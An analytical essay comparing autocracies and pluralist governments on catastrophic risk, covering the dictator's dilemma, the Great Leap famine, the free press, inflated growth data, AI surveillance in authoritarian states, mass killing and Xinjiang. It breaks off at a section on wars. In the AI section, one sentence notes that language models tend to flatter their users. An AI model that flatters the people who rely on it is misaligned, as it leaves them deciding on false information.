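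A bad autocrat may use the same tools to stay in power longer. The example so far counts each leader as one chance of disaster however long he rules, which favours autocracy. Suppose instead that one leader in twenty is bad and does harm in every year he holds office. Five long reigns and twenty short terms then both produce an average of five bad years a century. Having fewer leaders no longer makes the autocracy safer, and any checks on leaders make the pluralist country safer.

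Bad autocrats may also outlast good ones, since they are more willing to kill their rivals. If good autocrats rule for 20 years and bad ones for 40, an autocracy spends about 9.5 years of an average century under a bad ruler, nearly twice as many as if both ruled equally long. An elected leader who dismantles the checks on their power could stay just as long as a bad autocrat.

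## Whether rulers hear the truth

Advisers who fear a ruler may not even tell him that his people hate him. In late December 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's communist dictator, condemned unrest in the city of Timişoara in a speech from a balcony in Bucharest. Party officials had hastily gathered a crowd to cheer him, but it jeered. Film of the speech shows his shock, and within four days he and his wife were dead. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes him as apparently oblivious of how unpopular he was.

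### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1998 that this kind of ignorance is inherent in dictatorship. People who fear a ruler avoid saying anything that might displease him. The more they fear him, the less he knows about what they think, and the more reason he has to feel insecure. Wintrobe called this the *dictator's dilemma*.

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. He called this *preference falsification*. It misleads citizens as well as rulers, because people see others' feigned loyalty, not their real views.

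An invented example shows why the collapse can be so sudden. Ten people hate the regime, but each will protest only when enough others are already protesting. One will protest alone, two need two others each, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. At first, only the person willing to protest alone does so. But if one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, he joins in, which brings out the next person, and so on until all ten are on the street. A ruler who counted protesters the day before would have seen one, whether or not the other nine were about to join.

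Gehlbach and colleagues modeled when the dilemma is real. In their model, a ruler sees a public sign of support, such as a cheering crowd, and decides whether to send out his security forces, which is costly. An opposition group sees the same sign and decides whether to challenge him. Popular rulers always get cheers, and unpopular ones also get them if people are frightened enough. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 40% chance that he is popular. If people would cheer an unpopular ruler only one time in ten, hearing cheers raises his estimate to 87%. If they would cheer an unpopular ruler nine times in ten, it rises only to 43%, so he learns almost nothing.

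In a mildly repressive regime, the ruler and the opposition can both believe public displays of support, and the opposition doesn't revolt. In a very repressive regime, nobody believes them, but the security forces are already in place and easy to use, so the ruler deploys them every time and survives. The danger is in moderately repressive regimes, and only for rulers who were unlikely to be popular in the first place. Such a ruler may gamble that the support is real while the opposition gambles that it isn't, and sometimes he is overthrown, as Ceauşescu was.

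Wintrobe's conclusion that more power brings more insecurity therefore fails when a ruler's power is extreme. This raises the risk of catastrophe, because a ruler with enough police can remain ignorant and still stay in office. His subjects then lose whatever protection his fear of a revolt might have given them.

### Why a ruler may prefer a weaker adviser

Instead of relying on crowds, a ruler can hire people to find out the truth. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, explain why he might hire badly on purpose. Their model has four steps:

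1. The ruler is sometimes vulnerable to an opponent, but he can't tell when. He can take costly precautions or do without them, and he loses power only if he is vulnerable and has taken none.
2. He appoints an adviser to tell him whether he is vulnerable. He also chooses how competent the adviser is, from no better than a coin toss to always right.
3. An adviser who thinks the ruler is vulnerable can warn him and keep his salary. He can also say that all is well and collect a reward from the opponent if the ruler falls. If he has misread the situation, the ruler survives and punishes him.
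4. Whoever wins the struggle decides whether to kill the loser.

A competent adviser can betray a ruler more safely because he is less likely to misjudge whether the ruler is vulnerable. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable half the time, and the punishment for lying is as bad as losing five years' salary. An adviser who judges the ruler's vulnerability correctly 60% of the time will lie only for a reward worth more than five years' salary. That threshold falls to 20 months' salary for an adviser who is right 90% of the time, and to one year's salary for an adviser who is always right.

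An able adviser saves the ruler from needless precautions but is more likely to betray him. A ruler who expects to be executed if he loses office therefore has more reason to choose loyalty over ability than one who expects a comfortable retirement.

A ruler who kills his opponents may avoid a challenge for a while, but anyone who later topples him will assume that he would kill again if he regained power, and so has a reason to kill him first. Because he is more likely to be killed if he loses power, he chooses more loyal and less able advisers. He also has little reason to stop killing, because his reputation can't get any worse.

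The model also has an outcome without this decline, in which winners spare losers, so the stakes stay low and rulers keep able advisers. In nineteenth-century Mexico, for instance, 17 of the 54 leaders held office more than once. A ruler can also employ abler people if he appoints a council, because a traitor then has to count on his colleagues lying too. This may be one reason Jones and Olken found that individual autocrats mattered less for growth where they ruled through a party.

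However, the model explains less than its title suggests. In it, a ruler picks a weak adviser because this lowers his own chance of losing power, but he then becomes too cautious about threats to himself. To explain reckless wars, Egorov and Sonin add a claim from outside the mathematics, that advisers who are poor at judging the ruler's position will also give poor advice on matters where betrayal isn't an issue. This is plausible, but an adviser who is bad at spotting plots could still be good at judging a foreign army.

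### The decision to invade Ukraine

Egorov and Sonin apply the theory to Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Over his years in power, Putin relied increasingly on old personal connections instead of professional officials, and gave high government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards. Before the invasion, he ignored military and foreign-policy experts unless they fully supported the war. Egorov and Sonin think his inner circle failed to warn him of the likely consequences, but they don't think it betrayed him.

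Egorov and Sonin describe the evidence for a botched decision to invade Ukraine as anecdotal, and they cite mostly press reports for it. They first published their theory in 2023, after Russia's 2022 invasion, so the invasion inspired the model and can't serve as a test of it.

The model also isn't a theory of war. It doesn't explain why Putin wanted Ukraine or why he attacked in 2022 rather than five years earlier. *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War* (Sonin 2024) argues that no single model could explain the war, and that the war would not have happened without Russia's imperial tradition.

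Fear of Putin may not explain even the bad forecasts. American intelligence agencies, which answer to an elected government, correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine but expected Kyiv to fall within days. If Putin's advisers told him the same, then people who had no reason to fear him also made one of the advisers' worst mistakes.

### The Great Leap famine

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and reorganise its farms very quickly. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed more people than any other in history. Estimates range from 16.5 million to 45 million deaths, and one influential estimate is 30 million.

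During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials, whose careers depended on showing enthusiasm, greatly exaggerated their harvests. The government announced 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, a figure statisticians later cut to about 200 million. Believing these reports, the state took more grain from the villages to feed the cities and exported some to pay for machinery. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote privately to Mao about the campaign's failures. Mao dismissed him and began a purge of "right opportunists", which made it dangerous for officials to report shortages.

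But false reports can't be the whole explanation. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed about 800 to stay alive. There was enough food on average, so millions starved because it was in the wrong places. Meng and colleagues found that death rates were higher in regions that grew more grain per person, but only in the famine years. To avoid relying on false figures, they also estimated harvests from weather, growing conditions, population and land area, and the pattern remained.

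Their explanation is how the government set grain quotas. Officials based each region's quota on its past harvests and took a larger share from productive regions, aiming to leave farmers everywhere just enough grain to keep working. They fixed the quotas in advance and did not lower them when the harvest fell.

| Grain per person | Productive region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 kg | 250 kg |
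| Quota, fixed in advance | 200 kg | 50 kg |
| Left to eat if the harvest is as expected | 200 kg | 200 kg |
| Actual harvest, 30% lower | 280 kg | 175 kg |
| Left to eat after the quota | 80 kg | 125 kg |

People in the productive region have much less to eat, even though it still grows much more grain. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32% to 43% of the deaths. They cite Kung and Chen, who attribute roughly another 16% to the political radicalism of provincial leaders.

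Meng and colleagues blame the rigid quotas partly on weak state capacity. The government could not get news from the countryside quickly, and political tensions made this worse. It could strip a village of its grain but could not find out in time how much the village had harvested. A state may therefore become more dangerous if its power to act on people grows faster than its ability to learn what is happening to them.

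The government also reacted late. Death rates peaked in the spring of 1960, but it did not respond systematically until that summer, and it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside only in 1961. It then used up 30 million tonnes of reserves and began importing more grain than it exported.

### Famine and a free press

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Journalists report hunger early, and a government that ignores it risks losing the next election. Famine killed between two and three million people in British-ruled Bengal in 1943, but India has had no famine on that scale since independence, despite severe droughts. Sen liked to quote Mao's remark to party officials in 1962 that, without democracy, leaders can't know what is happening below them.

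Critics have found possible exceptions. People died of hunger under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005, where the president denied that there was a famine. The death tolls are disputed, and whether these were famines depends partly on the threshold used. All three killed far fewer people than China's famine.

Sudan is a stronger counterexample. It had an elected government from 1986 to 1989, yet a famine in the south in 1988 killed perhaps 250,000 people. Civil war had prevented many southern constituencies from voting, and most victims came from areas or ethnic groups that the government associated with the rebels. Elections may therefore protect only people whose votes a government needs.

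Central planning is a rival explanation for famines under autocracies. Meng and colleagues point out that over 60% of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in non-market economies, including the Soviet Union in 1932–33 and North Korea in the 1990s. Those countries had neither free elections nor private grain merchants, so it is impossible to tell from their record which absence mattered more.

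Sen himself pointed out that a free press can overlook a great deal of suffering. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared India's death rate in the mid-1980s, about 12 per thousand people a year, with China's, about 7. If India had matched China, some 3.9 million fewer Indians would have died each year. Over eight years that comes to 31 million, about the middle estimate of deaths in the Great Leap famine. The press reports starvation more readily than everyday undernourishment or a lack of clinics, and Indian governments seldom lost office over these everyday problems.

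Those deaths were avoidable under democracy, since the Indian state of Kerala had a death rate close to China's under the same constitution as the rest of India. But the comparison between India and China seriously weakens any claim that a free press and elections are enough to keep people alive. They seem to work well against sudden, visible disasters, but much less well against deprivation that voters have come to see as normal.

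### Growth figures and night lights

Autocracies misreport other things besides harvests. Stalin's government disliked the results of the 1937 Soviet census and executed the officials in charge. Most modern distortion is less violent, and economists can estimate it using satellite data.

For evidence on this, Easterly and Pennings cite Martinez (2022). *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* uses satellite data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 to compare reported growth with light at night, which rises with economic activity and is hard to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did, and Martinez estimates that they overstate annual growth by about 35%. In an example from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. After 20 years, such a government would claim that its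 economy had grown by 70% when it had grown by 49%.

This estimate assumes that light and real output are related in the same way under both kinds of government. Martinez found that differences in economic structure and development didn't account for the gap. The gap was also wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints, which makes deliberate overstatement the most likely cause. In an interview with VOA (2022), the American state broadcaster, he suggested that journalists, opposition legislators and freedom-of-information requests keep democracies more honest.

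Democracies report growth more honestly than autocracies, but they sometimes overstate it too. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors, also using night lights, found that over-reported growth in democracies tends to come before a rise in support for the government. An overstatement of about 1% went with a 0.5% increase in the number of people who intended to vote for it.

A ruler also won't necessarily believe a false growth figure. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that official output figures were unreliable, and that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead.

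### How autocrats find out

Autocrats know that people lie to them, and they have developed several ways to find out what the public really thinks. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, notes that some quietly run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up offices where citizens can bring petitions. They don't want citizens to find out how many others share their views.

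Some authoritarian rulers also leave the press a little freedom. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen has argued that China's leaders let journalists expose corrupt local officials, which helps the central government supervise those officials, but restrict reporting more tightly when discontent is high enough to be dangerous. *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2022) has a similar result, in which a government limits its censorship so that it can stay informed.

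Elections that the ruler partly controls can serve the same purpose. If he allows enough real competition, his opponents may take his victory as a sign that he is popular and stay at home, even though he won some votes by fraud. Better information doesn't necessarily make such a ruler gentler. The published version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach et al., 2025), concludes that managing information in this way can allow a ruler to be more repressive.

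These methods work best for problems that the ruler is happy to blame on someone else. A petition against a crooked mayor is useful to Beijing, but one that blamed the country's leader would be dangerous to send. The mayor also has a strong incentive to block petitions, because his superiors judge him on keeping the peace. A ruler learns little from a secret poll if people suspect that the pollster works for the police.

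The law professor Roderick Hills argues that uncertain succession in one-man regimes also makes officials and private citizens less willing to give the leadership information. He thinks competition between parties is one way to solve this problem, though it risks gridlock.

Open societies also act on falsehoods. Before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its government said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and neither Congress nor most of the press stopped it. Egorov and Sonin treat the war as a prominent exception to their pattern, and add that the decision to invade rested partly on dramatically underestimating the cost of civil war and reconstruction. Soon after the invasion, the American government's own inspectors told the public that the weapons did not exist, but by then the correction could help only with later decisions.

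### Whether AI tells rulers more

In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari argued that the desire to gather all information in one place, which handicapped twentieth-century dictatorships, would become an advantage with machine learning. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued the opposite. As Farrell later restated the argument, officials will falsify any number that affects their careers, and software trained on those numbers will give wrong answers.

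The software can also make its own errors worse. Suppose it wrongly marks a district as disloyal. The police patrol there more often, make more arrests and enter them into the system, which then rates the district as even more disloyal. This happens in democracies too, but far fewer people in an autocracy are free to point it out. Farrell describes the 2022 essay's claims as plausible rather than proven.

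The political scientist Eddie Yang ran 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, through a Chinese company's model for spotting politically sensitive content. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurate the model was, because people who censor themselves leave it fewer examples to learn from. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Accuracy fell further in crises, when people reveal what they really think, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

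Farrell reports that training the model on more posts of the same kind barely helped, but that adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, outside the censors' reach, improved it significantly. If so, autocrats' software depends partly on free speech elsewhere. Law, a former Hong Kong legislator, is more doubtful about foreign data in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), because the coded jokes on Weibo often look nothing like political talk on open platforms. He also points out that China still needs human censors for ambiguous posts. Newer language models learn from much more text than the system Yang tested, so Yang's results may understate what censors can do now.

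Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better software can't remove the problem, because real threats are rare. Suppose ten people in a million are planning a revolt, and a system is right about 99% of people. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one suspect in a thousand is a real threat. If officials raise the threshold for flagging someone to reduce false alarms, they will miss more of the plotters.

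Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change this. A system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms in the same population of a million. Even the cruder system narrows the search from a million people to 10,000, which would be very useful to secret police who don't mind punishing the innocent. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI already helps autocrats identify known individuals and filter predictable content. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) also describes how mass surveillance has become dramatically cheaper and less labour-intensive, though Law says it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced China's overall spending on public security.

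Local officials can falsify the data that rulers rely on. In 2022, during a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. Anyone in Beijing who used those codes to follow the epidemic would have seen data that looked very precise but was false.

Most of this evidence concerns censorship and policing. Little of it concerns whether AI can help a ruler notice that his own policy is failing, which matters more for the risk of catastrophe. In principle, AI could help. In Egorov and Sonin's model, an able adviser is dangerous because an opponent can reward him for lying. A ruler wouldn't have to fear this from software, unless an opponent bribed the people who run it. But language models tend to flatter their users, and engineers who are afraid of the ruler have little reason to correct that.

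Technology helps most when it can measure something without relying on people's reports. Satellites can now estimate harvests, and an autocrat can look at the same night-light data that Martinez used. With satellite images in 1959, China's leaders would have had much less reason to believe the harvest reports. But Peng Dehuai told Mao much of the truth that summer, and Mao dismissed him for it.

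## Which governments kill their own minorities

China's leaders did not set out to kill the tens of millions of people who died in the Great Leap famine, but governments have also killed on a huge scale deliberately. Pluralists expect this mainly from autocracies, where a persecuted group has no independent court to appeal to and no votes to offer. Defenders of strong authority expect it mainly where order has collapsed, while the third camp worries most about the strength of the state's army and police.

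### Rummel's count

In *Power Kills*, Rudolph Rummel, an American political scientist, estimated that governments murdered almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the number who died in battle. He called this killing *democide*, which includes the intentional killing of unarmed people, deaths from forced labour, and wartime killing that would now be a war crime, such as the bombing of cities. He attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union, 35 million to communist China and 21 million to Nazi Germany. He concluded that the more arbitrary power a government has, the more people it will murder.

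Rummel collected almost 8,200 estimates from over a thousand sources. For each regime he added up the lowest estimates for every event, then the highest, and chose a figure in between based on how good he thought the sources were. He grouped 219 regimes and other armed groups by how much power they had. His low total for authoritarian regimes was above his high total for democracies, and his low total for totalitarian regimes was above his high total for authoritarian ones. The ranking would therefore stay the same even with fairly large errors.

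But a range of estimates doesn't correct for a bias that the sources share. *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (Dulić 2004) compared Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia with demographic research and found them much too high, because many came from hearsay and very partisan writers. Rummel assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out. They often can't, because a guess can't fall below zero but can exceed the truth many times over. If a regime killed 100,000 people and the two available guesses are 50,000 and 500,000, the midpoint is 275,000.

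The Soviet total has a similar problem. Rummel estimated that almost 40 million people died in the labour camps over some 70 years. Soviet archives that opened later record fewer than two million deaths in camps and labour colonies between 1930 and 1953, the worst period. Those records are incomplete, but the gap is very large.

The genocide scholar Barbara Harff found that Rummel nearly always leaned towards the highest guesses, and she thought his definition too broad to help much in finding causes. He later raised his total to 262 million, adding more than 90 million deaths by increasing his figure for colonial rule and deciding that China's leaders had intended the Great Leap famine.

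Rummel's ranking of regimes is more reliable than his death totals, though it doesn't adjust for how many people lived under each kind of regime. He reports that the link between power and killing also held in statistical tests with over a hundred other variables. Harff accepts the link but calls power "a permissive condition, not a root cause". Saudi Arabia is one of the world's most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Rummel's theory doesn't explain why some autocracies commit mass murder and most don't.

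### Why some crises end in mass killing

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*, compared countries that were already in serious trouble. Her sample was 126 *state failures* (revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, and violent or disruptive changes of regime) that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, a government or its rival then committed *genocide*, a sustained attempt to destroy an ethnic, religious or national group in whole or part, or *politicide*, the same kind of attempt against a political group. This design compares Rwanda with Liberia, where a civil war did not lead to genocide, rather than with a stable country such as France.

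Many of the victims did not belong to a minority. Of the 37 episodes on her full list, 12 were purely political, and in Burundi an army led by the Tutsi minority killed members of the Hutu majority.

Six conditions made mass killing more likely: a history of upheaval, little foreign trade, autocracy, a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority, an earlier genocide, and an *exclusionary ideology*, meaning a belief system that justifies persecuting or eliminating some category of people. Autocracy multiplied the odds by about 3.4. A failing state with none of the six conditions had a 2.8% chance of genocide or politicide. For a failing autocracy with none of the other five, the chance was about 9%, and the risk grew quickly when conditions combined.

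| Conditions in a failing state | Chance of genocide or politicide | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Much past upheaval and little trade | 11% | 4–27% |
| The same, plus autocracy | 30% | 16–50% |
| The same, plus a minority elite | 52% | 27–77% |
| The same, plus an earlier genocide | 79% | 43–95% |
| All six, including an exclusionary ideology | 90% | 66–98% |

Ethnic diversity by itself made no difference.

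Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned*, found a flaw in the timing of Harff's data. For crises that led to mass killing, Harff used data from the year before the killing began, a year that a forecaster could not have identified in advance. For the others, she used data from around the start of the crisis. When Hazlett took every country's data from the year before its crisis, an earlier genocide and a minority elite no longer predicted mass killing. Autocracy still did, and its effect was somewhat larger, multiplying the odds by about 4.6.

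Full democracies rarely suffer state failure, so Harff was mostly comparing autocracies with partial democracies, and neither figure measures how much safer a secure democracy is. She notes that partial democracies, especially poor ones, fail considerably more often than autocracies. If they failed three times as often, a 2.8% chance of mass killing in each failure would make them about as dangerous overall as autocracies with a 9% chance.

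Other studies also suggest that partial democracy gives little protection. Hazlett found that mixed regimes had a higher risk than democracies once a crisis began. Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings*, used data from 1820 to 1998 and found that mass killing was less likely at very high levels of democracy, but that it did not decline steadily as democracy increased. According to *Rulers as Mass Murderers*, constraints on the ruler's decisions are associated with less mass killing, while wide political participation and open competition for the highest office are not. That finding supports the pluralist case for checks on rulers more than the case for elections.

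### Guerrillas and the strength of the army

Mass killing can be a way to win a war. Guerrillas are hard to find and defeat, but they often depend on local people for supplies, so a government may attack the villages that support them. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found mass killing significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in others, especially when the guerrillas had strong local support or seriously threatened the regime.

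This helps to explain why elected governments sometimes commit mass murder. In 1989 Marxist rebels in Sri Lanka were close to military victory. The government let the army act as it chose, and death squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people, mostly young men from poor rural areas. Harff describes this as one of the very rare recent mass murders by a democracy. The victims had the vote and, like most of the country's voters, were Sinhalese, but this did not protect them.

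A strong army could make such killing less likely, because it can defeat rebels without attacking civilians and can control its own soldiers, but it could also make killing easier. Chae (2025), in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, tested both ideas on conflicts between 60 governments and 195 rebel groups from 1990 to 2011. Greater military capacity was associated with more killing of civilians by autocracies and less by democracies. But in conflicts involving an ethnic group excluded from political power, it was associated with more killing under both kinds of government.

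Chae's examples are Somalia and Sri Lanka. In 2008 Somali government forces shelled residential areas indiscriminately as they lost control of the capital. Sri Lanka's army was far better funded, at about $151,000 per soldier in 2009 compared with about $2,000 in Somalia. In May 2009 the Sri Lankan army shelled an area near a declared no-fire zone, killing or wounding 430 Tamil civilians in two days.

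Hazlett found a similar pattern for genocide. Larger armies were associated with a higher risk under unconstrained rulers and a lower risk under constrained ones. But his model is fragile because it fits many variables to only 33 cases of mass killing. It also gives constrained rulers a higher starting risk, the opposite of what he expected. Chae has far more cases but mainly tests whether a government killed at least 25 civilians in a year, a threshold far below catastrophe.

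Sudan shows the danger of a state that is both brutal and weak. In 2003 its government put down a revolt in Darfur by giving local militias weapons, salaries and promises of land. The Rapid Support Forces grew out of those militias and have been at war with Sudan's army since 2023. They captured the Darfur city of El-Fasher in October 2025, and sieges and massacres in and around the city that year killed about 60,000 people, according to Africanews (2026). This was the kind of collapse of order that Hobbes feared, but an autocracy had created and armed the men who carried out the killing.

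### Where forecasters see the risk now

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025) ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing, which it defines as armed groups killing at least 1,000 civilians within a year because of the civilians' membership in a particular group. Myanmar, Chad and Sudan are the top three, India is fourth and China is 27th. The Wire reports that India has an estimated 7.5% risk of a new mass killing by the end of 2026, the highest of any country without one already under way.

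V-Dem now classes India as an electoral autocracy, so India's high rank does not clearly count against pluralism. The model also includes killing by rebels and militias, and it rates populous countries as riskier partly because more of them have had mass killings in the past. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) warns that such predictors are not necessarily causes. In tests on past data, about two in three countries that went on to have a new mass killing were in the model's top 30.

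*The Forecasts* (2024), from the Australian National University's Atrocity Forecasting Project, uses another model to forecast genocide and politicide from 2024 to 2026, and its results are quite different. Afghanistan, Pakistan and Somalia lead its list of 20 countries, which omits India, Myanmar and Sudan. The two projects forecast different kinds of event from different years of data, but their disagreement is still a reason not to read much into any one country's rank.

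### When "the people" means one people

Mann's *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005) makes the best-known argument that democracy can encourage such killing. It argues that rule by the people becomes dangerous when "the people" means a single ethnic group, because everyone else then looks like an obstacle to self-government. A nation-state that claims to speak for one people has a reason to remove the others, whereas an emperor could rule many peoples and play them off against each other.

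Mann thought the risk was greatest when two groups claimed the same territory, each had some hope of winning it, and war or a divided government brought radicals to power. He considered countries that were starting to democratise more dangerous than stable autocracies, and established democracies safer than either. He also accepted that the regimes that did the killing had usually abandoned democracy by then. His argument is therefore strongest against majority rule without protection for minorities, which Madison also feared.

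In *From Voting to Violence* (2000), the political scientist Jack Snyder argued that a move towards democracy can set off violence because leaders who fear losing power in elections can win support by posing as defenders of the nation against an enemy. This works best where the press, courts and parties are too weak to challenge them. Slobodan Milošević, a communist official who controlled Serbia's main television station, did this as Yugoslavia's communist system collapsed. In Burundi, a Hutu won the first free presidential election in June 1993. Tutsi officers murdered him that October, and the massacres that followed killed perhaps 50,000 people.

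Snyder recommends building courts and an independent press before holding elections, much as Huntington puts order first. But autocrats seldom build institutions that could restrain them, and democratisation can also rescue a minority. In 1989 Bulgaria's communist government drove more than 300,000 ethnic Turks out of the country. After the regime fell later that year, its successors restored Turks' right to use their own names, and a party with mainly Turkish support entered parliament.

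Settler democracies are a harder case for pluralists to explain, because their institutions worked well for the people they included. California's elected legislature paid militias to attack Native Californians in the 1850s. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that settlers and soldiers killed about 9,500 to 16,000 Native Californians from 1846 to 1873. Disease, hunger and forced labour killed many more, and the Native population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000. Mann argued that settlers often behaved worse the more they governed themselves, because officials in a distant capital had sometimes restrained them.

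Elected governments have also killed large numbers of foreigners and colonial subjects. During the Boer War of 1899–1902 in South Africa, British troops burned farms and moved families into camps, where about 28,000 Boers, mostly children, and at least 14,000 Black Africans died. Downes uses this war in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* to study when indiscriminate violence can defeat an insurgency. According to *Restraint or Propellant*, democracies fighting other states between 1900 and 2003 were significantly more likely than other regimes to kill over 50,000 noncombatants.

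Rummel replied that agencies hid such killing behind censorship and lies, so it happened where democratic control had failed. This explanation fits the British bombing of German homes, which ministers described to Parliament as attacks on military targets, but not the killings in California, which the legislature openly voted to fund.

In most of these cases the victims had no vote. The same was true of most Rohingya in Myanmar, where the army killed thousands of them in 2017 and drove about 700,000 into Bangladesh. The country had elected a civilian government two years earlier, but the constitution gave civilians no control over the army. Pluralist institutions give much weaker protection to people they exclude, and a majority can decide whom to exclude.

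### Xinjiang

A capable state can crush a minority without killing large numbers of people. Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to more than 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. In 2014, after Uyghur militants had killed dozens of people at a railway station and a market, the government began a "Strike Hard" campaign there. From 2017 officials sent huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims to camps without trial. Leaked records list reasons for detaining people such as wearing a veil, applying for a passport or having too many children.

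Police collected fingerprints, iris scans and DNA from much of the population and searched people's phones at checkpoints. A system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined these records with other data and listed people for investigation. Human Rights Watch, which reverse-engineered the system's police app in 2019, found that it treated people as suspicious if they used too much electricity or avoided the front door. According to a leaked bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and arrested another 706.

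Besides software, the government needed buildings, guards and detailed household registers, and it sent more than a million officials to visit or stay with families and report on them. It was using what Mann calls infrastructural power in the service of despotic power. False alarms do little to limit a state willing to lock up two-thirds of the people its software flags.

Satellite images, leaked police files and former detainees' testimony confirm the detention camps in Xinjiang. Official statistics show that the region's birth rate fell by about half between 2017 and 2019, as the authorities enforced birth limits and sterilised many more women. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

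Nobody outside the government knows how many people it held. The usual estimate of a million or more comes from a few leaked figures and extrapolation from local reports. China's government calls the camps vocational training centres and says all the trainees had "graduated" by the end of 2019, but many detainees later received formal prison sentences. The American government calls the campaign genocide, mainly because of the forced sterilisations and the camps, while the UN office did not use the word. There is good evidence of torture and deaths in custody, but none of killing on the scale of the cases on Harff's list. The Early Warning Project cautions that its data may not fully reflect conditions in Xinjiang.

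### Whether quiet counts as a benefit

Chinese officials say the campaign ended terrorist attacks in Xinjiang. If it did, a fair comparison should weigh that benefit against the harm. If the state held 500,000 people for a year each, and a year in a camp is as bad as losing six months of life, the detentions were as bad as losing 250,000 years of life. If each victim of terrorism loses 40 years, the campaign would have to prevent more than 6,250 deaths to outweigh that harm, before counting the separated families and the children never born. Attacks and riots had killed hundreds of people in the decade before the campaign.

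Nothing in Xinjiang before 2017 came close to Syria's civil war, which killed hundreds of thousands, and the Chinese state was far stronger than Syria's. Defenders could reply that a similar war was the real alternative to repression, but a government can justify almost any repression by comparing it with a hypothetical war.

Years without war are also a misleading measure of good government. Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018) quotes research by Uzonyi and Hanania on all civil wars between 1946 and 2006. They found that peace lasted longer after wars in which the government had committed mass killing, because its opponents were less able to fight again. Killing that began only after the war ended made another war more likely. Ranking countries by years of peace would therefore place some governments higher because they had killed their opponents.

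Order is valuable because it makes people safer, so it should count as a benefit for those it protects. But people who are too frightened to protest do not benefit from the absence of protest.

### Causes that come together

Among the crises Harff studied, exclusionary ideologies were twice as common in autocracies as in democracies, and autocracies also had more past upheaval. She judged this overlap between risk factors too small to undermine her model, but it is almost complete among the worst cases. The Soviet Union, Maoist China, Nazi Germany and Khmer Rouge Cambodia all had unchecked rulers and an ideology that marked out enemies, and all four regimes took power after war, revolution or economic collapse. We therefore can't tell from these cases how many people the same ideology would have killed under a leader whom others could stop.

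Autocracy can also appear in the data shortly before the killing of a minority without being its original cause. A civil war gives a government reasons to suspend elections, and a regime planning to persecute a minority has reasons to silence courts and newspapers first.

Most of the evidence concerns killing well below the level of a catastrophe. Only four episodes on Harff's list have low estimates of a million or more deaths: Pakistan in 1971, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, Afghanistan from 1978 to 1992 and Sudan from 1983. She later lowered her figure for Cambodia, though not below a million. No established democracy committed any of the four, but Pakistan's army attacked what is now Bangladesh after a party from there won the national election, and Sudan's killing continued under the elected government of 1986 to 1989.

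Isolating the effect of limits on a ruler's power would require comparing governments that differ in those limits but face similar rebellions, with similar armies and similar hostility to the rebels' ethnic group. Chae's study comes closest to this comparison, and in it democracy's advantage was weakest for the groups that governments had already shut out of power.

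## Which governments start disastrous wars

Foreigners have no vote in the country that attacks them, so a government holds back from starting a war mostly because of what its own people or elite expect to lose. This restraint weakens when they expect to lose little. When two strong states fight, each can also devote its whole economy to the war. The Second World War killed some 70 million people in the eight years after Japan invaded China in 1937.

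### Democracies against democracies

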